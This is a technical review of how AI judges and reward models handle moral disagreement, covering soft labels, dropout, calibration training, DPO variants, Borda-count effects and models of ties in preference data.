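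So an existing preference dataset is a poor source of *moral* disagreement. People might divide evenly over the advice to the daughter because one response is twice as long. The team therefore has to write responses of similar length and style, and ask people the same question as the judge. Changing the question can greatly change how much people agree. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people assessed the same 100 dilemmas. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. If the judge's prompt contains one principle, such as kindness, the team should compare its probability with a human vote on kindness, not with a vote on what the daughter should do overall.

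### Adding randomness to the model

One remedy for overconfident models is to perturb them. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 open models, using scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios vary along nine dimensions, such as the number of people, their age, and whether they are crossing legally. The team measured the probabilities each model gave to "1" and "2" after the word "Case" and defined confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred case.

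Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident about almost everything, and most Llama models were much less so. People in the original experiment strongly preferred to save more lives but were divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both. This suggests that a model's confidence depends more on how its developer built and trained it than on the moral question.

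Kwon and colleagues then applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of the model's attention weights while it is answering. For people and for each model, they calculated how much each of the nine features changed the chance of being spared, and took the distance between the two sets of numbers:

L2 = √Σ(δ_human − δ_model)²

With 10 percent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to human judgments. Llama-3.1-70B's distance from them fell from 0.703 to 0.550, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 1.808 to 1.300. Seven models moved further away, including Llama-3.2-1B, whose distance rose from 1.170 to 1.291, and one did not change. The gains mostly held when the labels changed from "Case 1/2" to "Option A/B", though one model's improvement shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

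These distances compare averages over 10,000 scenarios, so they can't show whether a model is uncertain in the right ones. Random choices favour neither the young nor the old, so adding randomness tends to pull a model's average preferences towards zero. If being young raises the chance of being spared by 0.6 for a model and 0.1 for people, halving the model's effect cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 without making the model any better at recognising a hard case. Where people have a strong preference, this can increase the gap. Kwon and colleagues note that dropout can reduce alignment on age and species, two dimensions on which people in the Moral Machine had strong preferences.

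Their entropy analysis doesn't settle the matter either. It splits entropy the same way as the prompt-noise test, but across *scenarios* instead of wordings. In that test, a large remainder D was a warning sign. Here the remainder is called mutual information, and a large value may be desirable, since a model that confidently spares the larger group each time should give different answers when the groups swap places.

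Dropout increased mutual information and left the average entropy within a scenario almost unchanged, so it did not soften every answer, at least as measured by the probabilities of the two cases. But the increase doesn't show that the model became more sensitive to the content of the scenarios. Suppose a model gives Case 1 a probability of 0.95 in 80 percent of scenarios and 0.05 in the rest. Its average probability for Case 1 is 0.77, and its mutual information is 0.49 bits. If random disturbances reverse enough answers to make the split even, the average becomes 0.50 and mutual information rises to 0.71 bits, although each answer is as confident as before and the reversals were unrelated to the people in the road.

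The team also had three people answer 100 questions without knowing which answers came from which version of Qwen3-1.7B. Dropout reduced the mean squared error between the model's choices and the average human choice from 0.369 to 0.263. But if the error is on a scale from 0 to 1, answering 0.50 every time would give an error of at most 0.25, which is lower than both.

A direct test would average several dropout runs for each scenario and check whether the model's entropy correlates better with the split in human judgments than it does without dropout. Nobody appears to have published such a test for moral dilemmas. Kwon and colleagues say that a model should ideally learn moral uncertainty from its training data instead of having it injected afterwards.

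### Training a judge to predict the split

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict how a population would divide over two responses. If the team has several votes on a pair, it can fine-tune the judge to write their average as its probability, with the usual loss for text:

L = −Σ log P(next token | the pair and the preceding tokens)

This loss treats the number as text, so nothing in it makes 0.65 a smaller mistake than 0.95 when the right answer is 0.55.

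If there is only one vote per pair, the judge can learn by reinforcement. It states a probability p that telling the father is better, and gets the Brier reward, where y is 1 if the voter preferred telling and 0 if not:

R = 1 − (p − y)²

If a share q of the population prefers telling and the judge gives telling a probability of p, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest when p equals q. When q is 0.55, a judge that outputs 0.55 gets an average reward of 0.75, and one that outputs 0.95 gets 0.59. The judge is never shown the split for any single pair, but over many similar pairs it gets the highest reward by estimating that split.

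This training cut the mean squared error between the judge's stated probability and the share of votes from 0.126 to 0.076 for the small open model Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.182 to 0.089 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen also gave the same verdict in both orders 90 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. For the same total of 50,000 votes, one vote on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten on each of 5,000.

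Much of the improvement in error could come from softer answers alone. Li and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides all the judge's log-probabilities by one constant. Compared with using the token probabilities directly, this reduced error about four fifths as much as training did for Gemma, and about two thirds as much for Qwen. But training did more than soften the answers, since it also raised Gemma's agreement with the majority from 81 to 87 percent, while temperature scaling left that agreement unchanged.

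The bigger limitation is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people. When Russo and colleagues gave models personas with an age and gender drawn from the forum's users, the results were slightly further from the human verdicts than those of ordinary GPT models. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs that three people had labelled. The trained Gemma agreed with the majority 73 percent of the time and GPT-4 66 percent. But this test used only the majority vote, so it could not show whether the judges had learned where people disagree. The method is practical, because one human vote on each of many moral comparisons is enough data for it.

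### When human opinion is the wrong standard

A judge would pass this check perfectly if its probability always matched the share of people who prefer A. It would predict opinion accurately, but people can be divided on a question that the stated principles settle, or agree on one that the principles leave open.

People can agree on a question that the principles leave open. If 95 of 100 people would tell the father, they have ranked honesty above kindness or thought of something that isn't on the list, such as his right to say goodbye, and they may not all have the same reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) examines how people and models can reach the same verdict on different grounds, and treats the majority label as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". A judge that confidently sides with the 95 has matched public opinion, which the team may want, but the verdict doesn't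 follow from the principles.

People can also disagree when the principles are clear. If a principle requires accurate medical advice and half of the voters believe in a useless remedy, the vote will split evenly over a response that recommends it. A judge that reports 0.50 confidence to match the vote would reproduce the mistake of that half. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14 percent of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Radharapu and colleagues accept that disagreement alone is not enough reason for a model to be neutral.

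Separating mistakes from real differences in values is difficult. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake and remove only plain errors, such as a misread instruction. They acknowledge that asking annotators for their reasons helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Asking would expose the false belief about the remedy. It would help less with a dispute over the dying father in which everyone has the facts right, because calling one side mistaken means taking a position on the moral question.

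The result also depends on whom the team asks and whether those people have seen how others voted. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large differences between groups of annotators in how they label individual items. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people for verdicts on everyday dilemmas, then showed some of them how Reddit users had split, without any arguments. After seeing the split, people changed their verdict or became less confident 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group. Reddit users can read one another's comments before posting, so the verdicts in Russo and colleagues' data may not be independent. A team that collects its own votes should hide earlier votes from later voters.

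The check is still useful when a judge fails it. A judge that returns 0.50 when nearly everyone prefers one response and no principles conflict is probably at fault. If people are deeply divided, a score of 0.99 needs an explanation, which may be that many of them overlooked a clear principle.

### Divided opinion and shared indifference

A vote share of about 0.50 can also come from two opposite situations. Fifty of 100 people may be sure that the daughter should tell her father while the other fifty are sure that she should not, or all 100 may think that the two responses are equally good and pick one at random because the survey makes them choose. Xu, Santosh and Plank distinguish disagreement, which is a difference between people, from a tie, which is a judgement that one person can make and everyone may share.

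The difference matters for training. If everyone is indifferent, the trained model can give either response without objection, but if people are divided, half of them will think it gave a dying man's daughter bad advice, whichever response it gives. A judge that returns 0.50 in both situations would pass the check described so far, because a forced choice records the same human share for both.

Fifty confident people on each side give the same split as fifty hesitant people on each side, but only the hesitant group resembles a single uncertain judge. The team can tell the two cases apart by letting people answer "neither is better" and asking how sure they are. Chen and colleagues measured certainty separately for each side in 135 Reddit dilemmas and found that, when opinion was close to evenly divided, either the majority or the minority could be more certain.

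## Training a reward model on soft labels

A reward model learns the same thing from a label of 0.55 regardless of the reason for that label. The loss function determines what it learns, and most of the uncertainty in the soft labels can disappear once a team trains a policy on the reward model's scores.

### Where a soft label stops pushing

Let p be the soft label for response A (telling the father). As before, d is the gap between the scores of A and B, and σ(d) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives A for that gap. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the two probabilities:

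L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Its slope has a simple form:

dL/dd = −p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p

The slope is the prediction minus the label. Training widens the gap d when the prediction is below the label and narrows it when the prediction is above. It stops changing the gap when the two are equal, at d = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the label. For a label of 0.55, d is 0.20.

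Suppose other comparisons have already taught the reward model to favour candour, so it gives telling a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. With a label of 0.55, the slope of the loss is 0.35, so training narrows the gap. If the team rounds the label up to 1, the slope is −0.10 and training widens the gap, with no finite limit, even though the judge barely favoured telling.

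Clamping labels at 60 percent limits the score gap that any single label can train the model toward to 0.41, and clamping at 80 percent limits it to 1.39. The limit applies to each comparison, so the whole range of scores can be wider. Suppose a judge is certain that response A is better than B and that B is better than C, and the team clamps all three pairwise labels at 60 percent. The scores can't be 0.41 apart in every pair, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. If the pairs carry equal weight, the closest fit puts A and B 0.27 apart, B and C 0.27 apart, and A and C 0.54 apart.

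Hard labels can preserve uncertainty if the team draws them at random from the soft label instead of rounding it. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing a fresh hard label on each pass through the data. With a soft label of 0.55, A would win about 55 percent of the passes. The slope is σ(d) − 1 when A wins and σ(d) when B wins, so it averages to σ(d) − p, the same as with the soft label. Rounding makes A win every pass and discards the 45 percent assigned to B.

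### Tests of soft against hard labels

In tests, classifiers trained on soft labels learned where people disagree. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used three datasets with many human labels per item, covering images, politeness and whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the full distribution of labels were at least as accurate as models trained on the majority label. On average, their probabilities also diverged 32 percent less from the shares of people who chose each label, and the correlation between model and human entropy was 61 percent stronger.

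Results for reward models are more mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama models on either the share of annotators who preferred a response (soft labels) or the majority's choice. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the MultiPref dataset, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9 percent against 71.7), but soft labels predicted human preferences better, with 59.3 percent accuracy against 57.1 and a mean squared error of 0.236 against 0.295. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, soft labels were slightly better on both tests.

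The difference mattered more in reinforcement learning. When Fang and colleagues used the scores only to pick the best of several responses, the two kinds of label performed about equally. When they trained policies on the scores, the policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse, as measured by a larger reward model that served as the standard. This is probably because picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

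*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) provides a counter-example, using reward models that check individual steps of a solution. The soft label for a step was the share of eight continuations that reached the right answer. Hard labels did substantially better once the team had filtered out noisy data. A step is either correct or not, so a label of 0.75 on a correct step is an error. A soft label would also be an error on a moral comparison that the principles clearly settle but a weak judge is uncertain about.

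### How policy training magnifies a small gap

In the standard method, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. A small β makes movement cheap. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the known solution, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives

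π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^(d/β)

A reward model that has fully learned a soft label has e^d = p / (1 − p). If the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are therefore (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), which is the tenth power of p / (1 − p) when β is 0.1.

| Label for A | Reward gap | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
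| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.99% |

*How often the fully trained policy writes A rather than B, starting from even odds.*

So a judge that favours telling the father by 55 to 45 produces a policy that recommends it almost nine times in ten. Even the tight 60 percent clamp from *Constitutional AI* would let that rate reach 98 percent at this β. The same mechanism amplifies prompt noise. If a change in wording moves the judge's average from 0.45 to 0.55, the policy moves from 12 percent to 88 percent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that policy training can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model.

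The trained policy also depends on the reference model's starting odds. A label of exactly 0.50 leaves those odds unchanged, so if the reference model recommends silence nine times as often as telling, the trained policy will too. With a label of 0.55 for telling and β at 0.1, the policy would still recommend telling only 45 percent of the time. Reference models commonly have such lopsided odds. Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses from two small models and found that the reference model's relative probability for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, possibly because the responses differed in length.

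In practice, training often stops before it reaches the optimum, which limits the effect but doesn't change the optimum. Rescaling rewards can also remove the influence of the gap's size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, scores several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. If every response in the group gets the same reward as either A or B, a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 4.6 give the same training signal.

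### What would keep the policy undecided

Setting β to 1 would make the policy's odds match the judge's only if the reference odds are even. It would also weaken training on questions that aren't open. A policy that matched a label of 0.95 would write the worse response one time in twenty, which is bad if that response is dangerous. In principle, a team could use a large β only on the prompts it has already found to be open.

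Xiao and colleagues instead drop the reference model from the objective and maximise the average of r(y) − ln π(y), where r(y) is the reward for response y and π(y) is the model's probability of producing it. The second term rewards variety, and the solution makes π(y) proportional to e^(r(y)), so a label of 0.55 leads to a 55 percent share whatever the starting odds. The plain version failed on the small model OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard training. This was probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and each received some probability.

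The team then applied the new term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the average divergence between the policy's odds and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The policies therefore matched the reward model's probabilities more closely, though far from exactly.

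*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) optimises pairwise preferences directly instead of scoring each response, to find a policy that no other policy beats on average. This helps when preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can represent. But it doesn't preserve a close split between two responses. If telling beats silence in 55 percent of comparisons, the unbeaten policy always recommends telling, unless a penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

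A policy that matched the 0.55 perfectly would still give each daughter one answer. Of a hundred women with the same question, about 55 would be advised to tell their father and 45 not to, purely by chance. That seems hard to defend for moral advice. The team could instead add a response C, which sets out both considerations and asks what the father would want to know. If the judge is split between A and B but prefers C to each with probability 0.60, the policy at β = 0.1 magnifies that preference and produces the balanced response about 97 percent of the time.

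This requires data that contain responses like C and a judge that prefers them for the right reasons. C will probably be longer than A and B, and judges tend to favour longer responses. The approach also replaces two contested answers with one preferred answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that training designed for diversity can still lose diversity by collapsing several acceptable responses into a single target.

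### Soft labels in direct preference optimisation

Many teams skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. The method reverses the formula for the best policy. If that policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(reward/β), then the probabilities of any policy imply a reward for each response, and the implied gap between A and B is

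h = β [ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

When the judge prefers A, ordinary DPO minimises −ln σ(h), which is the hard-label loss with h in place of d, so h again has no finite target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces its limit on drift from the reference model only at the optimum, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

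The simplest way to add soft labels is linear interpolation, or conservative DPO, which weights the losses for the two possible verdicts:

L = −p ln σ(h) − (1 − p) ln σ(−h)

Training now stops at h = ln(p / (1 − p)). But h includes the factor β, so the policy's odds still change by e^(h/β), and a label of 0.55 leads to the same 88 percent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows more generally that, under mixed preferences, DPO and training with a separate reward model have the same optimal policy if both use the same β.

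Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed an alternative. They replace π(A) with the geometric average π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p), swap the exponents for π(B), and do the same for the reference model. The exponents combine, and the loss becomes

L = −ln σ((2p − 1)h)

The two losses differ in how strongly they push A up relative to B. The push is p − σ(h) for interpolation and (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)h)) for geometric averaging.

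| Gap h | Interpolation, p = 0.50 | Geometric, p = 0.50 | Interpolation, p = 0.55 | Geometric, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2.2 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.04 |

*Push towards A at three stages of training; a negative number is a push towards B.*

At p = 0.50, interpolation pulls the two responses' implied rewards back towards equality whenever other training separates them. Geometric averaging gives no gradient, so the comparison has no effect. Furuta and colleagues regard the pull as unnecessary when two responses are equally good. It could still be useful, since it stops training on other comparisons from separating rewards that should be equal. But if the 0.50 reflects prompt noise or a missing verdict, the team has no reason to hold the rewards equal, and geometric averaging is the better choice.

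At p = 0.55, geometric averaging initially pushes the model towards A with a tenth of the force of a hard label. Like a hard label, it keeps pushing however large the gap becomes, so the model can still learn a slight preference as a strong one.

Furuta and colleagues compared the methods by training a small PaLM 2 model on soft labels from a larger one, with each label averaged over both orders of the responses. Most labels in the existing datasets were between 0.95 and 1, so the team generated new, more closely matched pairs. They also built a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film, and made a second version of it without the most confident labels.

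| Dataset | Hard labels | Interpolation | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, labels of 0.80 and above removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

*How often the trained model's response beat one from the larger PaLM 2 model, from Furuta and colleagues.*

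Geometric averaging had the highest win rate on every dataset, and interpolation did worst where modest labels were most common. But the larger PaLM 2 model supplied the labels, the rival responses and the verdicts. The trained models also always chose the most likely next word, so the test could not show whether a policy's probabilities had stayed near 55 to 45 or moved to 99 to 1. Interpolation was the most accurate on average at predicting which response the labelling model preferred. For open moral questions, that accuracy may matter more than a higher win rate.

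Nobody appears to have published a newer direct comparison of the two losses. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses soft scores from AI judges in another variant of DPO, designed to be robust to unreliable preference data. The closest recent evidence on hard and soft labels is the comparison by Fang and colleagues, which used separate reward models.

### What one score learns from mixed verdicts

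A reward model gives each response a single score, which must reconcile verdicts from many comparisons that the judge may have judged on different grounds. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as the identity of a human voter. When a team draws one principle per comparison, as Bai and colleagues did, the principle is also hidden context, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

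Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses. Halpern and colleagues prove this in their survey using the same slope as before, the prediction minus the label. At the optimum, these differences sum to zero across a response's comparisons, so its average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted chance, so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The result assumes unlimited data and scores that can vary freely.

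Suppose the data contain three responses to the daughter: tell him, keep silent, or lie and say that her brother is abroad. Honesty ranks telling above silence and silence above the lie. Kindness ranks silence first, then the lie, then telling. The team draws honesty 60 percent of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. Telling beats silence in 60 percent of verdicts and beats the lie in 60 percent, while silence always beats the lie. The Borda counts are:

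- telling: (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60
- silence: (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70
- the lie: (0.40 + 0) / 2 = 0.20

Silence gets the highest score, about 0.31 above telling, although telling wins most verdicts against each of the other responses. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select it. If the reference odds are even and β is 0.1, the policy chooses silence over telling about 95 percent of the time. If the team had left out the lie, which nobody wants, telling would have led by 0.41 and the policy would have chosen it 98 percent of the time.

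If the team rounded each pair's verdicts to the majority verdict, the order would reverse again, because telling would win both of its contests and come first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. The choice between soft and hard labels can therefore change which response ranks first, as well as by how much.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count, and that the ranking depends on which responses a team samples, however much data it collects. In one example, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 percent of the sample switches the order of the other two. In another, one group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours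 the medium summaries, although long and short ones have higher average rewards. The same tendency would help a response that fairly presents both sides of the daughter's choice, but also a bland one that avoids the question.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The information is a minor inconvenience to the majority and could matter enormously to the minority, but the comparisons count each person's preference equally. They proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

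### Scores with a spread

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Telling the father could then have a wide spread, because it scores high for honesty and low for kindness, while a response acceptable on both grounds would have a narrow one.

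The team tested this on HH-RLHF, where people had labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. For the version with means and standard deviations, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the model detected the conflict even though its training data didn't mark which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness.

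They then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. For the version with a fixed list of scores, the rate was 32.1 percent when the team ranked responses by their average score. It fell to 13.4 percent when they used a pessimistic estimate based on the lowest 1 percent of each response's score distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

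However, comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. A label of 0.55 fits a gap of 0.13 between the means with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 1.3 with a spread of 10. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change any of the predicted probabilities. Because each comparison involves only one prompt, that number could in principle differ between prompts, so a wide spread on the daughter's question would not prove that it is more contested than another question.

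Their solution adds two coarse labels to each response, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to as much as 82.1 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the same kind of model without the extra labels. The labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so some of the gain may reflect what those models had already learned. On a moral question, the team would also need a judge that can rate a response on its own, which may be no easier than choosing the better of two.

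In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models instead of one, and weight them so that the share preferring A matches the share of people who prefer A. Each new model focuses on the comparisons where the existing group fits worst. On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the human shares better than any single model could by always siding with the majority. This is a weak comparison, because a single model trained on soft labels can also predict a 55 percent share. The advantage of using several reward models is that each can train its own policy, and the policies can then give different answers that reflect the disagreement.

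A developer could show the daughter several of those answers or merge them into one. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the spread of opinion. They add that an answer can look neutral and still favour one side through its framing.

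## Recording ties

A tie is a verdict that neither response is better, which differs from a soft label of 0.50, where A wins half the time and B wins the other half. Teams get ties from a judge in several ways, and these ties do not all mean the same thing.

### Where ties come from

The most direct way to record a tie is to let the judge answer "A", "B" or "tie". Judges may rarely use the third option, as Radharapu and colleagues found with most models on moral dilemmas. A "tie" may mean that both responses are equally kind, that both are equally cruel, or that the judge can't weigh kindness against honesty. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave human annotators one label for two equally good responses and another for "both bad / cannot judge". This keeps bad pairs out of the ties, but the second label still mixes pairs of bad responses with pairs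 the annotators couldn't judge.

A judge can also score each response separately, with a tie when the scores match. On a coarse scale, responses of different quality often get the same score. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often a judge's separate scores conflicted with its direct comparisons, for example when two responses had equal scores but one won the comparison. For GPT-4o the rate was 28 percent on a five-point scale and 24 percent on a 100-point scale. A finer scale produces fewer false ties, but it records a preference even when the difference in scores is meaningless, such as 71 against 72.

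Many teams show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the two verdicts differ. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus b to the score of whichever response comes first. If A leads by d without the bonus, the judge puts A ahead by d + b when A comes first and by d − b when A comes second, so the verdicts differ whenever b is larger than d. A judge that gives the first of two equal responses a probability of 0.90 has a b of 2.2 in log-odds. It will tie every pair in which an unbiased judge would give the better response a probability below 0.90. An unbiased judge that always picked the response with the higher probability would record almost no ties. The tie rate therefore depends heavily on position bias, and the daughter's question could be recorded as a tie because of that bias alone.

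A team can instead average the probabilities from both orders and count anything between, say, 0.40 and 0.60 as a tie. But the width of the band is arbitrary, and the number of ties also depends on how the team obtained the probabilities.

Some methods infer ties during training without asking for them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) gives each pair a probability of being a tie. On MultiPref, this probability averaged 8.1 percent when annotators were unanimous, 9.0 percent when they diverged and 10.0 percent when most of them called the pair a tie. The averages rise in the right order, but they are so close that the method is unlikely to identify individual ties reliably.

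### How often people declare a tie

Human votes give a rough standard for a judge's tie rate. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 percent across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. One pair in ten had a tie rate above 22.9 percent. The rate was 21.1 percent among closely matched models, and across all pairs, ties tended to be less common when the winner's lead was larger (correlation −0.575).

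People therefore declare more ties when models are close, but even then they pick a winner in almost four out of five votes. Two models can be evenly matched overall because each clearly wins on different prompts, so we can't tell from a high tie rate which comparisons between them are close. These votes are on general chat, and people may use the tie option differently on moral questions.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

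The Bradley-Terry formula leaves no probability for a tie. Two extensions from statistics add one. Both start from a response's strength, λ, which is e raised to the power of its score. Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, is

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_A λ_B))

where ν sets how common ties are. If both responses have a strength of 1 and ν is 1, the probability of a tie is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or one third. With ν at 0, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

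P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's version, from 1967, is

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_A λ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Here ν is at least 1, and setting it to 1 gives Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference. In their model, the judge perceives the gap between two scores with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, ln ν. When ν is 2, two equal responses again tie a third of the time.

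The formulas differ once the strengths do. Suppose A has a strength of 4 and B of 1, a score gap of 1.39.

| Formula | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | none | 20% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Davidson designed his formula so that the ratio of wins equals the ratio of strengths, here 4 to 1. If that formula describes the judge correctly, a team can drop the ties, fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula to the remaining verdicts and still get the right gap. If Rao and Kupper's formula is correct instead, the ratio of wins is 6 to 1, and dropping the ties inflates the gap to 1.79.

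Forcing a choice has the opposite effect. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people forced to choose in a tied pair pick at random. The ties then split evenly between the two sides, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of only 0.92 in the Davidson case and 1.25 in the Rao-Kupper case. The assumption is doubtful for an AI judge, which is likely to settle tied pairs by position or length and so train the reward model to score responses by these features.

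In both formulas, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, and ν usually has the same value for every pair. A tie is therefore the same evidence that the scores are close, whether it is between two rewordings of the same advice or between honesty and kindness.

### Tied pairs in preference optimisation

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both formulas into DPO. They put the policy's implied reward gap, h, in place of the score gap and minimised −ln P(A beats B) for a win by A and −ln P(tie) for a tie. They set ν so that equal responses would tie half of the time. (Their Davidson formula has 2ν where the one above has ν, so their value of 1 corresponds to 2 here.)

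Training on a win raises the gap h, and training on a tie moves it back towards zero. At h = 2.2, the gradient towards zero from a tie is 0.25 under Davidson's formula and 0.71 under Rao and Kupper's. A soft label of 0.50 under linear interpolation falls between them, at 0.40. All three losses are lowest when h is zero, so a perfectly learned tie or 0.50 label preserves the reference model's existing preference.

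In the translation experiments, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. In the experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the team trained a model with ordinary DPO and treated each post's pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie.

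Adding the tied pairs to the training data, with the slightly higher-scoring member of each labelled the winner, made ordinary DPO perform worse. The tie-aware versions performed about as well with the tied pairs as ordinary DPO did without them, and stayed closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, with β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 33 percent of the ties under the Rao-Kupper rule, compared with 72 percent for the Rao-Kupper version. However, accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 percent with ordinary DPO to 75 percent with the Rao-Kupper version.

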